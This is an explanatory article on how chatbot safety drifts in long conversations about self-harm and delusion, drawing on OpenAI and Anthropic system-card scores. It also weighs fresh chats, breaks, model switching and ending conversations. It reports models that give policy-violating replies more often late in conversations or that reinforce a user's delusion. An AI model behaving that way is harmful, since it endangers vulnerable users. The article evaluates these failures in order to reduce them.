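The model must therefore have failed at least a third of these self-harm tests before the update. Afterwards it might have failed 10% of them if $b$ was 60%, or 40% if $b$ was 40%. The failure rate in ordinary use would be different, because OpenAI designed the tests to be challenging.

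A model failed a third of these tests in May, seven months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The two results are compatible because the October chart covered requests for instructions, while the May tests covered requests whose danger depended on earlier messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures closer to a rate for ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all turns.

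This is a replay test, so the new model was continuing conversations that contained the older model's replies. A random sample also contains few very long conversations, so their failure rate could be much higher without noticeably changing the average. The evidence for the improvement is weak, because OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false positive for each category of content and didn't correct for testing several. If it tested ten categories and none had changed, on average one would still appear to have changed.

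### Simulated conversations in system cards

OpenAI also tests its models in long conversations with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies and try to provoke bad ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the score is the share of all the model's replies that follow policy, whereas the company's standard tests score only the last reply. The table shows the self-harm scores from that card and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August.

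| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 91.1% |

Scores from different cards aren't comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell by almost 11 points between May and August, and the model went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant to slightly behind. OpenAI notes that it revises its tests and graders and uses the latest versions of older models.

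In the August card, the biggest gain came with the June update. If the May update included the training on risk that emerges over time, that training made little difference to the results of this test. GPT-5.6 Sol then lost much of the gain, as the share of bad replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. If each reply failed independently, the chance of at least one bad reply in a ten-reply conversation would rise from 29% to 65%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figures would be lower.

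OpenAI acknowledged that the drop was statistically significant but found no increase in bad replies in experiments with real users. Both results could be right, since few real users push as persistently as the simulated ones. The experiments may also have included too few people in crisis to detect a difference. OpenAI said it would investigate.

The reasoning models show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the self-harm score rose from 90.4% for GPT-5.1 to 97.7% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 93.7% for GPT-5.5. Long-conversation safety doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable.

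These scores have two weaknesses as measures of drift. They don't separate early replies from late ones, so a model that fails occasionally from the start could score the same as one that fails only after 30 turns. The blogger thezvi also points out in *GPT 5.5* that the tests measure only whether the model violated policy. A curt reply with a hotline number could pass even if it made the user feel worse.

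OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which typically no single message reveals that the user may intend harm. OpenAI ran them on the model alone and with "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. This comparison is more useful because it keeps the model fixed, so it can isolate what the extra information contributes. OpenAI reports significant gains for the new model on all of these tests.

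### Better models and better instructions

In Anthropic's tests of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the newer models are better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

Later Claude models improved less steadily. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changing the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over multiple turns, and that the claude.ai system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of both single messages and longer exchanges.

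When a better system prompt fixes a problem, the model could already respond well but didn't do so by default. Changing the prompt takes little time or money, but it doesn't automatically protect people who use the same model through another company's app, which has its own system prompt. The benefit may also shrink in conversations much longer than those tested if the model's attention to the opening instructions fades.

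When a model first objects may also matter. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a potentially harmful request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. An early objection stays in the context, so if a model's past replies influence its later ones, it should be easier for the model to object again.

### Fresh chats, breaks, other models and endings

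Companies can also change the product around the model. The four main options each affect a different part of the conversation, so if one works, it would suggest a different cause of drift than the others would.

| Measure | What it changes | What success would suggest | Cost of using it needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a fresh chat | The context | Earlier text contributed to the drift | The user loses useful history |
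| Suggesting a break | The user's state, if they take the break | The user's state contributed | A brief interruption |
| Switching to another model | The weights | The first model handled the context badly | A sudden change of tone |
| Ending the conversation | Whether there is another reply | Very little | The user loses help, perhaps in a crisis |

The last column matters because false alarms are common when the problem is rare. Suppose that a detector recognises 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, the share of flagged users who really show the signs is

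$$\frac{0.0007 \times 0.9}{0.0007 \times 0.9 + 0.9993 \times 0.01} \approx 6\%$$

A product could reasonably suggest a break to all of them, but ending all their conversations would be hard to justify. Detectors also miss some people at risk. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in certain higher-risk ones.

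**Fresh chats** remove whatever in the earlier text was causing the drift. This probably helps some models, because GPT-5.4 did worse in *DelusionEval* when researchers restored hundreds of earlier messages. Allan Brooks's delusion also ended after he described it in a new chat, although that chat was with a different company's model. But if a model becomes more careful as worrying messages accumulate, as GPT-5.2 Instant did with Lee, a fresh chat removes the messages that made it careful. Microsoft's turn limit for Bing forced fresh chats on everyone, including people whose long conversations were going well.

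Safety summaries can restore the warning signs, but they reduce privacy because the company keeps notes about what may be the worst moments of a person's life. The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary described a novelist's plot as a real threat, the error could affect the next chat. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies with and without summaries, but this is weak evidence about the few people whose summaries contain mistakes.

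**Break reminders** don't require anyone to analyse what the user wrote, so they intrude least on privacy. ChatGPT was showing them during very long sessions in August 2025, but OpenAI's announcements give no figures for their effect. A break doesn't change the context, so the model will continue from the same text when the user returns. Any benefit has to come from what the user does during the break, which may be sleeping, eating or talking to a friend. That could be enough to interrupt a feedback loop, but someone who believes the world's security depends on the next message will probably ignore the reminder.

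**Switching models** is better supported, because replay tests show large differences between models that continue the same conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* describes the safer models as capable of reasoning.

A reasoning model isn't always the safer choice. In OpenAI's results published with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6% on the mental health test. The default model scored 25.1% in August and 94.4% after the October update, so switching to GPT-5 Thinking would have raised the score before the update and lowered it afterwards. On messages expressing an intention to self-harm, however, GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.9%, compared with 89.3% for the updated default model.

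Someone who has confided in a warm chatbot for weeks may also take the new model's formal, cautious replies as rejection, especially if the change is sudden. The risk is greater if the safer model is also colder. In the *FIGS* tests, an instruction to prioritise accuracy made Gemini much more likely to ignore or dismiss users' feelings. Scoring only the reply doesn't show whether a distressed person would stay to read it. Changing the tone gradually, with an explanation, might work better, but it would leave the user with the riskier behaviour for longer.

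**Ending the conversation** stops drift in that chat, but the model can then no longer correct itself. A user in crisis loses a possible route to help, and can open a new chat without the warning signs from the first.

Another option is to involve another person, though this intrudes more on users' privacy. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact who can receive a notification if the user may need support. This gives users more control, but it works only if they set it up before a crisis and the system detects the crisis when it begins.
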